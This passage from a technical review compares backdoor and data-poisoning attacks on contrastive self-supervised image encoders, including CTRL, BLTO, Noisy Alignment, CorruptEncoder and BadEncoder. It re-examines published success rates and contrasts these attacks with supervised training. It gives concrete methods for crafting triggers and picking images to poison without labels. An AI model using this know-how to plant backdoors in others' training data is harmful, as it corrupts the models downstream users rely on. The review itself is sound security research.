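The clearest evidence comes from the two patch rows, which have the same pattern, class and number of poisoned images and differ only in the patch's position. In the corner, where crops usually miss it, the patch does no better than guessing among ten classes. The gap between CTRL and the patch is harder to interpret because the two triggers also differ in size, shape and strength. CTRL's success rate ranged from 42.3% to 83.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 20.4% to 39.2% on ImageNet-100.

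All these CTRL scores were measured with a trigger twice as strong at test time as in training. Li and colleagues needed a test-time trigger five times as strong as the training one to reach their headline figure of 99%. When the trigger was equally strong in training and testing, the attack on SimCLR with CIFAR-10 scored 36% in one of their experiments and 67.3% in another.

They also examined the embeddings directly. For each of 1,000 triggered images, they found the 100 nearest embeddings among augmented clean images and counted how many came from the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and later fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, with a lag. At the best trigger strength, CTRL therefore places triggered images among those of the target class before anyone trains a classifier. This is much stronger support for entanglement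 than the two-dimensional plots in most of these papers, which can distort distances.

When the downstream task did not include the target class, the classifier still tended to assign triggered images to similar classes. When trucks were the target in pre-training, for example, it favoured buses, pickup trucks and trains.

The attack's success depends on factors the attacker does not control. On CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 85.3% with ResNet-18 to 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2, although Li and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to the encoder's architecture. Blurring, which removes fine detail, also defeats the trigger on some datasets, as Sun and colleagues found on ImageNet-100.

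A trigger can also fail because it is too similar to an augmentation. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an ideal encoder that gives all augmented versions of an image the same embedding. If the trigger is itself one of the augmentations, such as a colour filter, adding it changes neither the embedding nor the classifier's output. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of an ideal encoder, and real encoders are not perfectly invariant to augmentations.

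Zhang and colleagues trained encoders to respond to faint triggers that work well in supervised learning. Across six combinations of datasets, the average success rate was 10.9% for a slight warping of the image, and 21.5% and 25.9% for two photo filters. A visible patch, which they tested with a related attack, averaged 96.9%. Their own trigger, which they optimised to differ in colour from augmented images, averaged 99.1%. The attacker trains the encoder in this work, so the 99.1% isn't evidence of how well poisoning works. The low rates are still relevant to poisoning, because a trigger that fails even when the attacker controls training is unlikely to work for someone who can only add images.

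### Splitting the trigger and the target between views

CTRL keeps the trigger in both views, whereas another group of attacks exploits crops that separate the trigger from the target. PoisonedEncoder, an early example from 2022, joins two pictures in one image so that random cropping sometimes makes them a positive pair. It was designed to cause the misclassification of particular inputs the attacker picks in advance. When Li and colleagues tested it on arbitrary triggered images, its success rate stayed at chance level on all three datasets.

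*CorruptEncoder* (2022) adapts the idea to triggers. Each poisoned image combines an object from the target class, a background and a trigger, arranged so that one crop is likely to show the object and another the trigger. One aim was to use fewer target-class images than the patch attack, which uses hundreds.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues replaced the plain background with a complete picture of something else, which carries the trigger. The aim of this attack, Noisy Alignment, is that the encoder also learns to discard the rest of the triggered picture. They compared the attacks on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images each, and found these success rates in per cent:

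| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CorruptEncoder, improved version | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |

*CorruptEncoder* reports much higher success rates than earlier attacks. In this retest, the attack beat the patch only on MoCo v2 and SimCLR, the methods with negative pairs, and did much worse on the other two. Part of the reason may be that Chen and colleagues measured success at the end of training, after the late decline they had seen with this attack. Noisy Alignment did best on all four methods, although its lead over the patch on BYOL was only 1.2 points. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 72.6% to 85.6%.

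Restricting the crops confirmed that Noisy Alignment depends on cropping. When every crop had to cover at least 80% of the image, so that both views contained most of both pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, so some of the effect may come from a worse encoder. However, a worse encoder alone would not normally bring the success rate below the 1% expected from guessing.

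### Does the trigger have to be in both views?

These results seem to contradict an earlier experiment by Saha and colleagues. They tested whether their patch worked because cropping sometimes left it in only one view, so that training tied it to the target-class object in the other. They changed MoCo v2's training so that one view of each poisoned image came from the patched photograph and the other from the same photograph without the patch. With this change, an average of 52 images were mistaken for the target class, compared with 461 for the normal attack and 23 for a clean encoder. They concluded that their attack probably does not work this way. Their explanation is that the patch looks almost the same in both views, so the encoder learns to detect it, and it becomes part of the context of the target class.

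Noisy Alignment relies on the same kind of pairs that were useless in this experiment. In an additional test, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker access to the training batches and paired a triggered picture of another class directly with a clean picture of the target class. Only one view in each pair contained the trigger, yet the success rate was 97.3% on MoCo v2, the method Saha and colleagues had used.

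The most likely explanation for the apparent conflict is that the pairs differ in what the two views share besides the trigger. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, both views come from the same photograph of, say, a Rottweiler. The encoder can match them by the dog, and does so best if it ignores the trigger patch, so training makes it insensitive to the trigger. In Chen and colleagues' pairs, the pictures have little else in common, so the encoder has to give the trigger an embedding like that of the target class.

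Saha and colleagues also added the patch to both views of random images from all classes, using a further 0.5% of the data, to help the encoder learn the patch. The count was still only 47. This fits the same explanation, since the additional images teach the encoder to detect the patch but don't link it to any particular class.

However, the two experiments also differ in which images carry the trigger. Chen and colleagues put it on images of other classes, as at test time, while Saha and colleagues put it only on images of the target class. The attacker's access to the batches may also have produced more malicious pairs. A useful test would pair two different photographs of Rottweilers, with the patch on one of them. The attack should work better than with two views of one photograph if shared content is what matters, but it should still fail if the trigger has to appear on other classes.

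The results so far suggest two ways to link a trigger to a target class. When the trigger appears in both views of an image, the encoder can learn it as a feature of the class it appears with. When it appears in only one view, the encoder can learn to give it the embedding of whatever the other view shows. Both depend on training that pulls the embeddings of positive pairs together.

### Optimising the trigger, and a trigger that needs no backdoor

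The attacks so far use a fixed pattern. Sun and colleagues instead searched for a trigger that would remain effective through training. Their attack, BLTO (bi-level trigger optimisation), alternates between training a stand-in for the victim's encoder on poisoned data and adjusting a network that generates the trigger, so that triggered images land closer to target-class images in the stand-in's embedding space. The attacker periodically restarts the stand-in so that the search does not settle on a trigger that is only better than similar ones.

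With a poisoning rate of 1% and a stand-in trained with SimSiam, BLTO's success rate against victims trained with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam was 84.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. Simulating the victim's training helped, since without it the rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.0% for SimCLR and 17.4% for SimSiam. Without trigger optimisation, the rate fell to 12% to 13%, close to chance. BLTO's poisoned images had low alignment loss and high uniformity loss, which fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that the attack resists the push between poisoned images.

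The experiments also varied the temperature of SimCLR's loss. A higher temperature makes the loss push similar images apart less strongly, so it should help the attack. Two tables in the paper's appendix appear to have swapped contents, because one lists a 90.88% attack success rate for an encoder without a backdoor. If they are swapped, BLTO's success rate rises with temperature as expected, but only slightly, from 90.9% at 0.1 to 96.8% at 0.8.

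When Chen and colleagues retested BLTO on CIFAR-10, its triggered images fooled encoders trained only on clean data 80% to 90% of the time. The optimised pattern contains so many features of the target class that even these encoders place the images near that class. BLTO's trigger is therefore partly an adversarial perturbation, and its raw score overstates the effect of poisoning. The retest also weakens the evidence from alignment and uniformity, since images that share a strong pattern would lie close together even without poisoning.

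Chen and colleagues correct for this by reporting a normalised score, which their figures suggest is the raw success rate minus that of a clean encoder:

| Dataset and method | Poisoned encoder | Clean encoder (implied) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1 points |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 51.0% | 17.2% | 33.8 points |
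| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 77.6% | 30.5% | 47.1 points |

The difference in attack success between poisoned and clean encoders understates the backdoor's effect on CIFAR-10. Because 90.3% of triggered images already fool a clean encoder, poisoning can add at most 9.7 percentage points, and it added 9.1. The experiment cannot show how well poisoning would work with a trigger that seldom fools a clean encoder. On ImageNet-100, where the trigger fools clean encoders less often, poisoning raises the success rate substantially.

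Sun and colleagues give very different figures for encoders without a backdoor, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100, possibly because they measured images without the trigger. A classifier with ten equally common classes assigns about a tenth of ordinary images to each class. Any attack with an optimised trigger needs a test of the same triggered images on a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues ran this test for their patch, so their much lower scores are easier to interpret.

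### How results change between papers

CTRL's success rate, like BLTO's, depends on who measures it. The next table compares results for CTRL on CIFAR-10, with success rates in per cent. Training runs did not use blur unless stated.

| Test | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, SimCLR | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, who designed CTRL | 1% | 80.5 | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
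| Sun and colleagues | 1% | 89.8 | 32.2 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, with blur | 5% | 72.4 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, without blur | 5% | 69.1 | 81.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

Chen and colleagues give their poisoning rate as 0.5%, but they report about 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Within their experiments, blur clearly accounts for most of the fall. But their recovery to 81.1% does not reproduce Li and colleagues' 85.3%, because they used five times as many poisoned images as Li and colleagues did.

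Sun and colleagues did not use blur in their test, so it cannot explain the drop in CTRL's success rate there. They attribute the drop to their better training procedure, which raised clean accuracy from about 80% to 90%. However, more accurate encoders do not always resist CTRL better. On ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues' SimCLR encoder was far more accurate than Li and colleagues' (71.1% against 42.2%), but CTRL's success rate was also higher (46.6% against 20.4%).

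Temperature is another possible explanation, since Sun and colleagues used 0.2 for SimCLR and Li and colleagues used 0.5. In the earlier example of two poisoned images with a similarity of 0.5, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the weight of each as a negative from 2.7 to about 12 times that of an unrelated image. Temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because the score also fell on BYOL and SimSiam, whose losses have no temperature. The downstream classifiers also differed. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, while Sun and colleagues assigned each image the class of its nearest neighbours.

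Other attacks vary as much, and the retests are not always lower:

| Attack and setting | Own paper | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10, SimCLR | not tested | 33.2 | 20.8 | 69.2 |
| Patch, ImageNet-100, BYOL | 29 | 7.6 | 13.9 | 70.2 |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 20.4 | own paper | 46.6 | 0.1 |
| BLTO, ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 96.5 | not tested | own paper | 51.0 |

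The 29% for the patch is the average count of 1,442 divided by the 4,950 images of other classes. Chen and colleagues got 70.2% with the same number of poisoned images, but they trained for longer and their encoder was more accurate (80.3% clean accuracy against about 62%). Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which may explain their low figure. Zhang and colleagues also compare poisoning attacks, but their scores for earlier attacks match those that Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues had already published, so the comparison does not replicate those results.

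*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, from May 2026, offers a more independent check, because it studies poisoning as a way to prove ownership of a dataset and has no attack of its own to promote. It tests six attacks in one framework with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. CTRL was highly sensitive to both the dataset and the training method. The patch was sensitive to the dataset, especially its resolution, but less so to the method. BLTO and Noisy Alignment were the most stable to changes in either. BLTO's stability alone does not establish a backdoor, however, since a trigger that fools clean encoders would also work across many settings.

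The researchers also found that triggered images had similar embeddings whatever their original class, even where the attack success rate was low. An encoder can therefore learn to group triggered images without placing the group in the target class. In terms of the earlier theory, training has linked the poisoned images to one another but not firmly to the rest of their class. In contrastive learning, the attack's success depends on the second link, so the success rate can be low even when the encoder responds to the trigger.

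### The attacker's labels

Although the victim trains without labels, most of these attackers need to know which images belong to the target class. Saha et al., Li et al. and Sun et al. all add their triggers to target-class images, while CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment need images of the target to build their composites. By choosing these images, the attacker supplies the class information that a changed label would supply in supervised learning.

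Poisoning rates are usually given as a share of the whole dataset, which understates how much of the target class is poisoned. Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, which was half of the target class. A rate of 1% is a tenth of a class in CIFAR-10, but all 500 training images of a class in CIFAR-100. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1,300 nautilus images in ImageNet-100, essentially the whole class. In these cases, the trigger almost perfectly marks class membership. When Saha and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.05%, or about 65 images, their patch had almost no effect.

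Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed without knowing any image's class. The attacker has a copy of an unlabelled dataset and can add a trigger to some of its images. An encoder trained without labels already places many images of the same class near one another, so the attacker can use the encoder's embeddings to find a group that probably shares a class. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing this group with a random choice. One used a standard clustering algorithm. In the other, contrastive selection, the attacker looked for images that were similar to one another and different from their nearest neighbours outside the group.

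On ImageNet-100, with SimCLR and a poisoning rate of 0.6%, the results were:

| How the attacker chose the images | Share from the most common class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Clustering | 94.3% | 40.3% |
| Contrastive selection | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| With labels, from the class that contrastive selection had found | 100% | 75.0% |

Every row has the same trigger and number of poisoned images. Only the choice of images changes, so this is some of the best evidence that the trigger gets its class from the images it appears on. The encoders in the first row had as many chances to learn the trigger, but the trigger did not indicate any class. A group in which only some images shared a class was not enough either. When Wang and colleagues removed either half of the contrastive criterion, 39% to 44% of the chosen images came from one class, and the success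 rate was only 1.8% to 3.3%.

The pattern held for other training methods. Contrastive selection reached 50.4% on MoCo v2 and 72.4% on BYOL, compared with 0.9% and 6.5% for random selection. The ranking of clustering and contrastive selection was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where clustering did better on SimCLR (98.8% against 88.2%) but worse on MoCo v2 (44.0% against 62.1%). These CIFAR-10 attacks poisoned 6% of the training images, which is more than half the number in a class.

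The attacker in these experiments does not choose the target class. Contrastive selection picks the group that stands out most in the embedding space, and Wang and colleagues define the target as the class that receives the most triggered images. Such an attacker can make a later classifier fail consistently, but needs at least some knowledge of the classes to cause a specific error, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

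## Side-by-side comparisons with supervised learning

Poisoning experiments show that contrastive training can move triggered images into a target class, but not that supervised training works differently. A network trained on labels might place triggered images in the same region. Testing this requires training both kinds of model on the same poisoned images. In 2023, Li and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of this kind.

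### One recipe for both attacks

Li and colleagues' TRL ("trojan learning") framework divides a poisoning attack into two steps, choosing the images and adding a trigger. In their main comparison, the attacker chooses images only from the target class. The supervised network receives them with their correct labels, which makes this a clean-label attack, while the contrastive encoder receives them without labels.

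They tested three kinds of trigger:

- The universal trigger is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels at a random position.
- The functional trigger is CTRL's frequency pattern.
- The dynamic trigger is a pattern that a generative network produces separately for each image.

The dynamic trigger worked poorly with correct labels, so it was added to images from all classes and their labels were changed. It was used only in supervised learning, so only the patch and frequency-pattern triggers allow a matched comparison with contrastive learning.

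The poisoning rate was 1%, and every encoder in the main experiments was a ResNet-18. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Supervised, patch and frequency triggers | Supervised, dynamic trigger | SimCLR, frequency trigger | BYOL, frequency trigger | MoCo, frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5 to 66.7 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 61.5 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.7 to 99.7 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 82.5 | 88.8 |
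| ImageNet-100 | 84.2 to 98.4 | 98.2 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 48.1 |

The supervised attacks with correct labels did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, probably because they poisoned only a tenth of the target class there and all of it on the others. On CIFAR-10, the network trains on thousands of clean images of the target class, lorries, so it can learn to recognise a poisoned lorry without relying on the trigger. On the other datasets, every target-class training image contains the trigger, so the network has little need to learn anything else about the class. CIFAR-10 is therefore the fairest of the three comparisons.

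Li and colleagues trained the supervised networks for 20 passes through the data and the contrastive encoders for 500, so that both reached a similar clean accuracy (about 82% on CIFAR-10). Matching accuracy removes one difference between the models but introduces another, because the supervised networks were stopped early. A supervised ResNet-18 can reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 with longer training.

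### How fast the loss falls

In supervised learning, the loss fell much faster on poisoned data than on clean data. With some triggers, the loss on poisoned data dropped almost to zero in the first few passes through the data. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, where learning to tell 100 classes apart is much harder than learning to notice a trigger. In contrastive learning, the two losses fell gradually and at similar rates with all three methods, although the loss on poisoned data was slightly lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The result was the same for the patch and the frequency pattern, and it also held for three other network designs trained with SimCLR, including the larger ResNet-50.

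Li and colleagues conclude that a supervised network learns the trigger from the poisoned data and image content from the clean data, as two nearly independent tasks. They argue that a contrastive encoder has to learn both from the poisoned images.

The supervised curves support their half of this argument well. A network that fits poisoned lorries long before it can recognise clean ones must be using the trigger. The contrastive curves are weaker evidence because the contrastive loss hardly depends on which pattern the encoder uses to match two views. With SimCLR's settings here (batches of 512 images and a temperature of 0.5), some idealised cases give:

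| What the encoder does | Loss on a poisoned image |
|---|---|
| Gives every image the same embedding | 6.93 |
| Matches the two views perfectly, with all other images at right angles | 4.94 |
| Matches poisoned images by the trigger alone, so that they all share one embedding | 5.00 |

The last case assumes that about ten of the 1,022 negatives are poisoned images, as expected at a rate of 1%. An encoder that ignored everything but the trigger would add only 0.06 to its loss. Similar curves therefore do not prove that the encoder learns the trigger and the content together, but they do show that the trigger does little to make it learn poisoned images sooner. This matters for defences that look for images a network learns unusually early.

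Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored SimCLR encoder, together with a classifier, on a small labelled set that included 50 poisoned images. The loss again fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. They attribute this to the labels, but the encoder had already learned the trigger, which would also make the poisoned images easier to fit.

### Separate clusters and the entanglement ratio

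In two-dimensional plots of the CIFAR-10 embeddings, the supervised network placed poisoned images in a cluster well away from clean target-class images, although both had the same label. In the contrastive encoders, the two groups overlapped.

Since such plots can distort distances, Li and colleagues also counted neighbours. They mixed equal numbers of images from every class with the same number of poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. For each of a separate set of clean target-class images, they found the k nearest embeddings in this pool. The entanglement ratio of a group c is the average share of those neighbours that belong to it. In slightly different notation:

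$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\Big[\,\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } f(x) \text{ that belong to } c\,\Big]$$

where D_t is the set of clean target-class images. Suppose that the target class is lorries, k is 5, and there are only two clean lorries to test:

| | Clean lorries | Poisoned lorries | Cars | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the first lorry | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
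| Neighbours of the second lorry | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Entanglement ratio | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The poisoned group has a ratio of 3/10, or 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the ten classes and the poisoned group make eleven groups, so random neighbours would give each group a ratio of about 0.09.

In supervised learning, the ratio of the poisoned group was about the same as that of any class other than the target. In contrastive learning it was much higher. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was about 31%, roughly equal to the ratio of the clean target-class images themselves. (The exact CIFAR-100 figure needs some caution. Li and colleagues describe sampling 800 images per class and another 1,000 from the target class, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so they must have reused images or changed the numbers.)

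The high contrastive ratio is informative only together with the attack success rate. If the poisoned images are target-class images, as they are in the training data, an encoder that ignored the trigger would put poisoned lorries exactly where it puts clean ones. The two groups would then have equal ratios, as they did for MoCo, even without a backdoor. The attack on MoCo succeeded 88.8% of the time, so the encoder was clearly responding to the trigger, but the trigger did not pull poisoned images out of their own class.

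The low supervised ratio is more surprising because the poisoned images began with both the content and the label of the target class, yet training still moved them away from that class.

The neighbour count in the 2022 CTRL paper, which Li and colleagues also call an entanglement ratio, avoids the problem because it starts from triggered images of all classes. A triggered image of a dog raises this ratio only if its embedding lands among those of lorries. On CIFAR-10, an encoder that ignored the trigger would score about 10% at most, since only a tenth of the triggered images show lorries, whereas CTRL reached 100%.

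The ratio in the 2022 paper is the better measure of whether a trigger moves images into a class, but the paper doesn't report it for supervised learning. Instead, it includes a two-dimensional plot from a supervised attack that poisoned images of all classes and labelled them as the target. That attack succeeded every time, and its triggered images formed a separate cluster. However, it differs from CTRL in which images it poisons as well as in how it uses labels. A direct comparison would need the ratio for both kinds of training on the same poisoned images.

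Li and colleagues may have come closer to that test in 2023 than their definition suggests. They report that the contrastive ratio first rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. If they measured the ratio on poisoned target-class images, it should start high, because a lorry with a very faint trigger is almost the same as an ordinary one. The initial rise makes more sense if they added the trigger to images from other classes for this measurement.

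### Overlap without a backdoor

An earlier comparison confirms that poisoned images can overlap with the target class when the attack fails. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 with four supervised attacks. They trained one network on the labelled data as usual. They also trained a SimCLR encoder on the same images without labels, froze it, and trained a classifier on top using all the labels, including the attacker's.

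| Attack | Images it poisons | Success, supervised (%) | Success, frozen SimCLR encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, with a 2 by 2 square | Any class, labels changed | 100 | 5.2 |
| Blended, a faint picture over the whole image | Any class, labels changed | 98.3 | 12.2 |
| WaNet, a slight warping | Any class, labels changed | 98.6 | 9.5 |
| Label-consistent, the square plus a perturbation | Target class, labels unchanged | 99.2 | 5.9 |

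Huang and colleagues plotted the embeddings for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. The poisoned images formed a separate cluster in both supervised networks but lay near images of their true class in the SimCLR encoders. In the label-consistent attack, the true class is also the target class, so the SimCLR plot shows the same kind of overlap that Li and colleagues found. However, the attack succeeded only 5.9% of the time.

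These supervised networks also had a clean accuracy of 94% to 95%, so stopping supervised training after 20 passes probably did not cause the separate clusters in the 2023 study.

Huang and colleagues argue that the attacks failed because strong augmentation damages the trigger and training without labels cuts its connection to the target. Damage plausibly explains the failure of the small square, but it is a less likely explanation for the Blended pattern, which covers the whole image. The images carrying that pattern came from many classes, so contrastive training had no particular class to tie it to. Wang and colleagues also got low success rates on CIFAR-10, from 6.1% to 14.9%, when they selected images at random.

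Supervised learning does not always produce separate clusters either. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, compared methods for detecting poisoned data across 56 attack settings. They found poisoned images harder to distinguish by their embeddings when a network was fine-tuned from a pre-trained model than when it was trained from scratch. They also describe a supervised clean-label attack whose optimised trigger is strongly entangled with the features of the target class, so entanglement is not unique to contrastive learning. Simple triggers seem to produce separation in supervised networks trained from scratch, where learning the trigger is an easy way to reduce the loss.

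### Cutting the encoder short

Li and colleagues investigated where in a backdoored SimCLR encoder the link between trigger and class forms. They cut the encoder after different blocks and trained a new classifier on each shortened version. A ResNet-18 has four main stages of two blocks each.

| Encoder cut after | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, block 1 | 64.5 | 15.2 |
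| Stage 3, block 2 | 72.1 | 54.2 |
| Stage 4, block 1 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Stage 4, block 2 (the full encoder) | 83.1 | 86.4 |

Clean accuracy and attack success both rise with depth, and Li and colleagues infer that the encoder processes the trigger and the image content together throughout. The figures better support a narrower conclusion, that much of the class information is available before the encoder links the trigger to the target class. After the first block of stage 2, the encoder already supports a clean accuracy of 64.5%, but the attack does little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The link forms mostly in stages 3 and 4.

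The experiment has no supervised counterpart. Attack success might rise with depth in a supervised network too, since deeper layers generally combine simple patterns into more complex ones. The result helps locate the backdoor in a contrastive encoder, but it doesn't show that contrastive backdoors differ from supervised ones.

### Making the trigger stronger

The best evidence for a difference comes from varying the trigger's strength. For the frequency pattern, strength is the amount the attacker adds to the chosen frequencies. Li and colleagues varied this amount from 0 to 1,000. For the patch, strength is its side length in pixels.

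In supervised learning, the success rate climbed quickly to around 100% with both triggers and stayed there. In contrastive learning, the frequency pattern's success rate rose to 100% and then fell sharply. The patch followed the same course, with these success rates in per cent on images of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Side of patch | Share of image covered | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
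| 5 | 2.4% | 57.0 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| 10 | 9.8% | 0.1 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| 15 | 22.0% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A larger patch is easier for any network to detect. In supervised learning, detection is enough for the attack to work, because the label ties the trigger to the target class wherever the triggered images lie in the embedding space. The success rate therefore levels off near 100% as the patch grows. In contrastive learning, the attack fails once the trigger becomes too prominent, as predicted by the theory that a moderately prominent trigger works best. Cropping can't explain this failure, since a larger patch is more likely to remain in the cropped image.

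This experiment is stronger evidence than the loss curves or the neighbour counts because it measures attack success under both kinds of training. It also changes the supposed cause directly, and the change has opposite effects on the two kinds of model.

In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues measured success on the whole test set, including the tenth of the images that belong to the target class. A trigger with no effect therefore scores about 10%, as the one-pixel patch does here. If they used the same measure in 2023, a score of 0.1% means that the classifier no longer recognises even lorries as lorries when they carry the patch. SimCLR would then be responding to the larger patch, probably by gathering the triggered images in a region that the classifier assigns to some other class.

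Li and colleagues estimated the mutual information between an image's embeddings with and without the trigger, to check how much of the original image remains in the triggered embedding. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In supervised learning, it fell quickly to its minimum while the attack kept working, so the trigger had replaced almost everything else in the embedding. In contrastive learning, it fell gradually, and the attack worked best while some of the image content remained. The estimate comes from only 2,000 pairs of high-dimensional embeddings, so the trend is more reliable than the values.

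The 2022 paper ran a similar experiment with the frequency pattern, and supervised success again stayed near 100% as the trigger became stronger. Li and colleagues explain that the contrastive success rate lagged behind the entanglement ratio because triggered images can drift some way from the target class before they cross a decision boundary. Over a certain range of trigger strengths, a contrastive attack can therefore succeed even though the triggered images are no longer among those of the target class. This is close to the supervised pattern, where triggered images form a separate cluster on the target class's side of the boundary, but nothing in contrastive training keeps the cluster there as the trigger gets stronger.

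The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. For the same 5-by-5-pixel patch, another table in the 2023 paper lists 33.2% for SimCLR instead of 57.0%, and 49.2% for BYOL instead of 34.6%. Its MoCo figures, 53.1% success and 80.6% clean accuracy, match those for SimSiam in the 2022 paper, which may be a copying error. The point of collapse probably also depends on the set-up. Chen and colleagues got a 69.2% success rate on SimCLR with an 8-by-8-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, though they used five times as many poisoned images. These discrepancies are too small to explain a fall to nearly zero in all three methods.

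The patch results also support the conclusion without relying on the frequency pattern, which often fails when training includes blur. If the finding held only for that pattern, it might have more to do with CTRL than with contrastive learning.

### Which kind of training is easier to attack?

A difference in mechanism does not tell us which kind of model is more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues provide a useful control in their 2025 paper on Noisy Alignment. They took the images that Saha and colleagues' patch attack poisons, half of the target class, and used them to train ordinary supervised networks as well as contrastive encoders. The success rates, in per cent, were:

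| Dataset | Supervised | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 24.8 | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 40.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

The attack worked better on every contrastive method than on supervised learning on ImageNet-100, but worse on all of them on CIFAR-10. Training without labels therefore does not consistently make a model more or less vulnerable. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ImageNet-100, where their attacks on supervised learning succeeded at least 84.2% of the time and their attacks on contrastive learning at most 48.1%.

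The results may conflict partly because the attackers poisoned different shares of the target class. On CIFAR-10, attacks on supervised learning succeeded 31.5% to 66.7% of the time when Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the class, and 80.9% when Chen and colleagues poisoned half. On ImageNet-100, the success rate was 24.8% with half the class poisoned and 84.2% to 98.4% with all of it poisoned. These results fit the idea that a supervised network relies less on the trigger when it can also learn the class from clean images. The triggers and training procedures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

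Attack success rates for contrastive learning are no more stable across studies. Pan and colleagues added triggers from supervised attacks to half of the images in a CIFAR-10 target class and got success rates below 10% with self-supervised training. Chen and colleagues' experiments gave rates of 40.1% to 69.2%.

All these matched comparisons use small networks and at most 100 classes. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests larger models, including a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 and a SimCLR ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet. But it uses different attacks for the two kinds of training, and in one of the contrastive attacks, BadEncoder, the attacker controls the encoder's training, so the results can't separate the effect of labels from that of the attack. In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues confirm another of Li and colleagues' observations, that contrastive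 encoders place poisoned images unusually close together, but they don't compare these encoders with supervised networks. The most useful experiment to repeat at a larger scale would be the one on trigger strength, with the same poisoned images and augmentations for both kinds of training.

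## Experiments on finished encoders: direct control and later uses

An attacker who controls the encoder can train it with a loss that specifies where embeddings should be. In experiments with such attackers, researchers can choose where triggered images are placed in the embedding space and then see how this affects a later classifier, though they can learn little about poisoning this way.

### BadEncoder's loss

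In 2021, Jia and colleagues took a finished clean encoder f and fine-tuned a copy of it, f′. Let x be one of the attacker's unlabelled images, x∗ the same image with the trigger, x_ref a reference image of the target class and s the cosine similarity. With one target and one reference image, as in the default set-up, the loss is L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

$$L_0 = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f'(x_*),\,f'(x_{\text{ref}}))\big], \qquad L_1 = -\,s(f'(x_{\text{ref}}),\,f(x_{\text{ref}})), \qquad L_2 = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f'(x),\,f(x))\big]$$

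L₀ pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image. L₁ keeps the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it, and L₂ does the same for all other clean images. With both weights set to 1, the loss reaches its minimum of −3 when every triggered image's embedding points in the same direction as the reference image's and no clean image's embedding has changed direction.

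L₀ alone would allow useless solutions, such as giving every image the same embedding. Jia and colleagues attacked a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, removing each loss term in turn. The later task was to classify images from STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, and the trigger was a white square in the corner.

| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
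|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.2 | 99.7 |
| Without L₀ | 76.5 | 9.5 |
| Without L₁ | 75.9 | 59.2 |
| Without L₂ | 50.1 | 9.1 |

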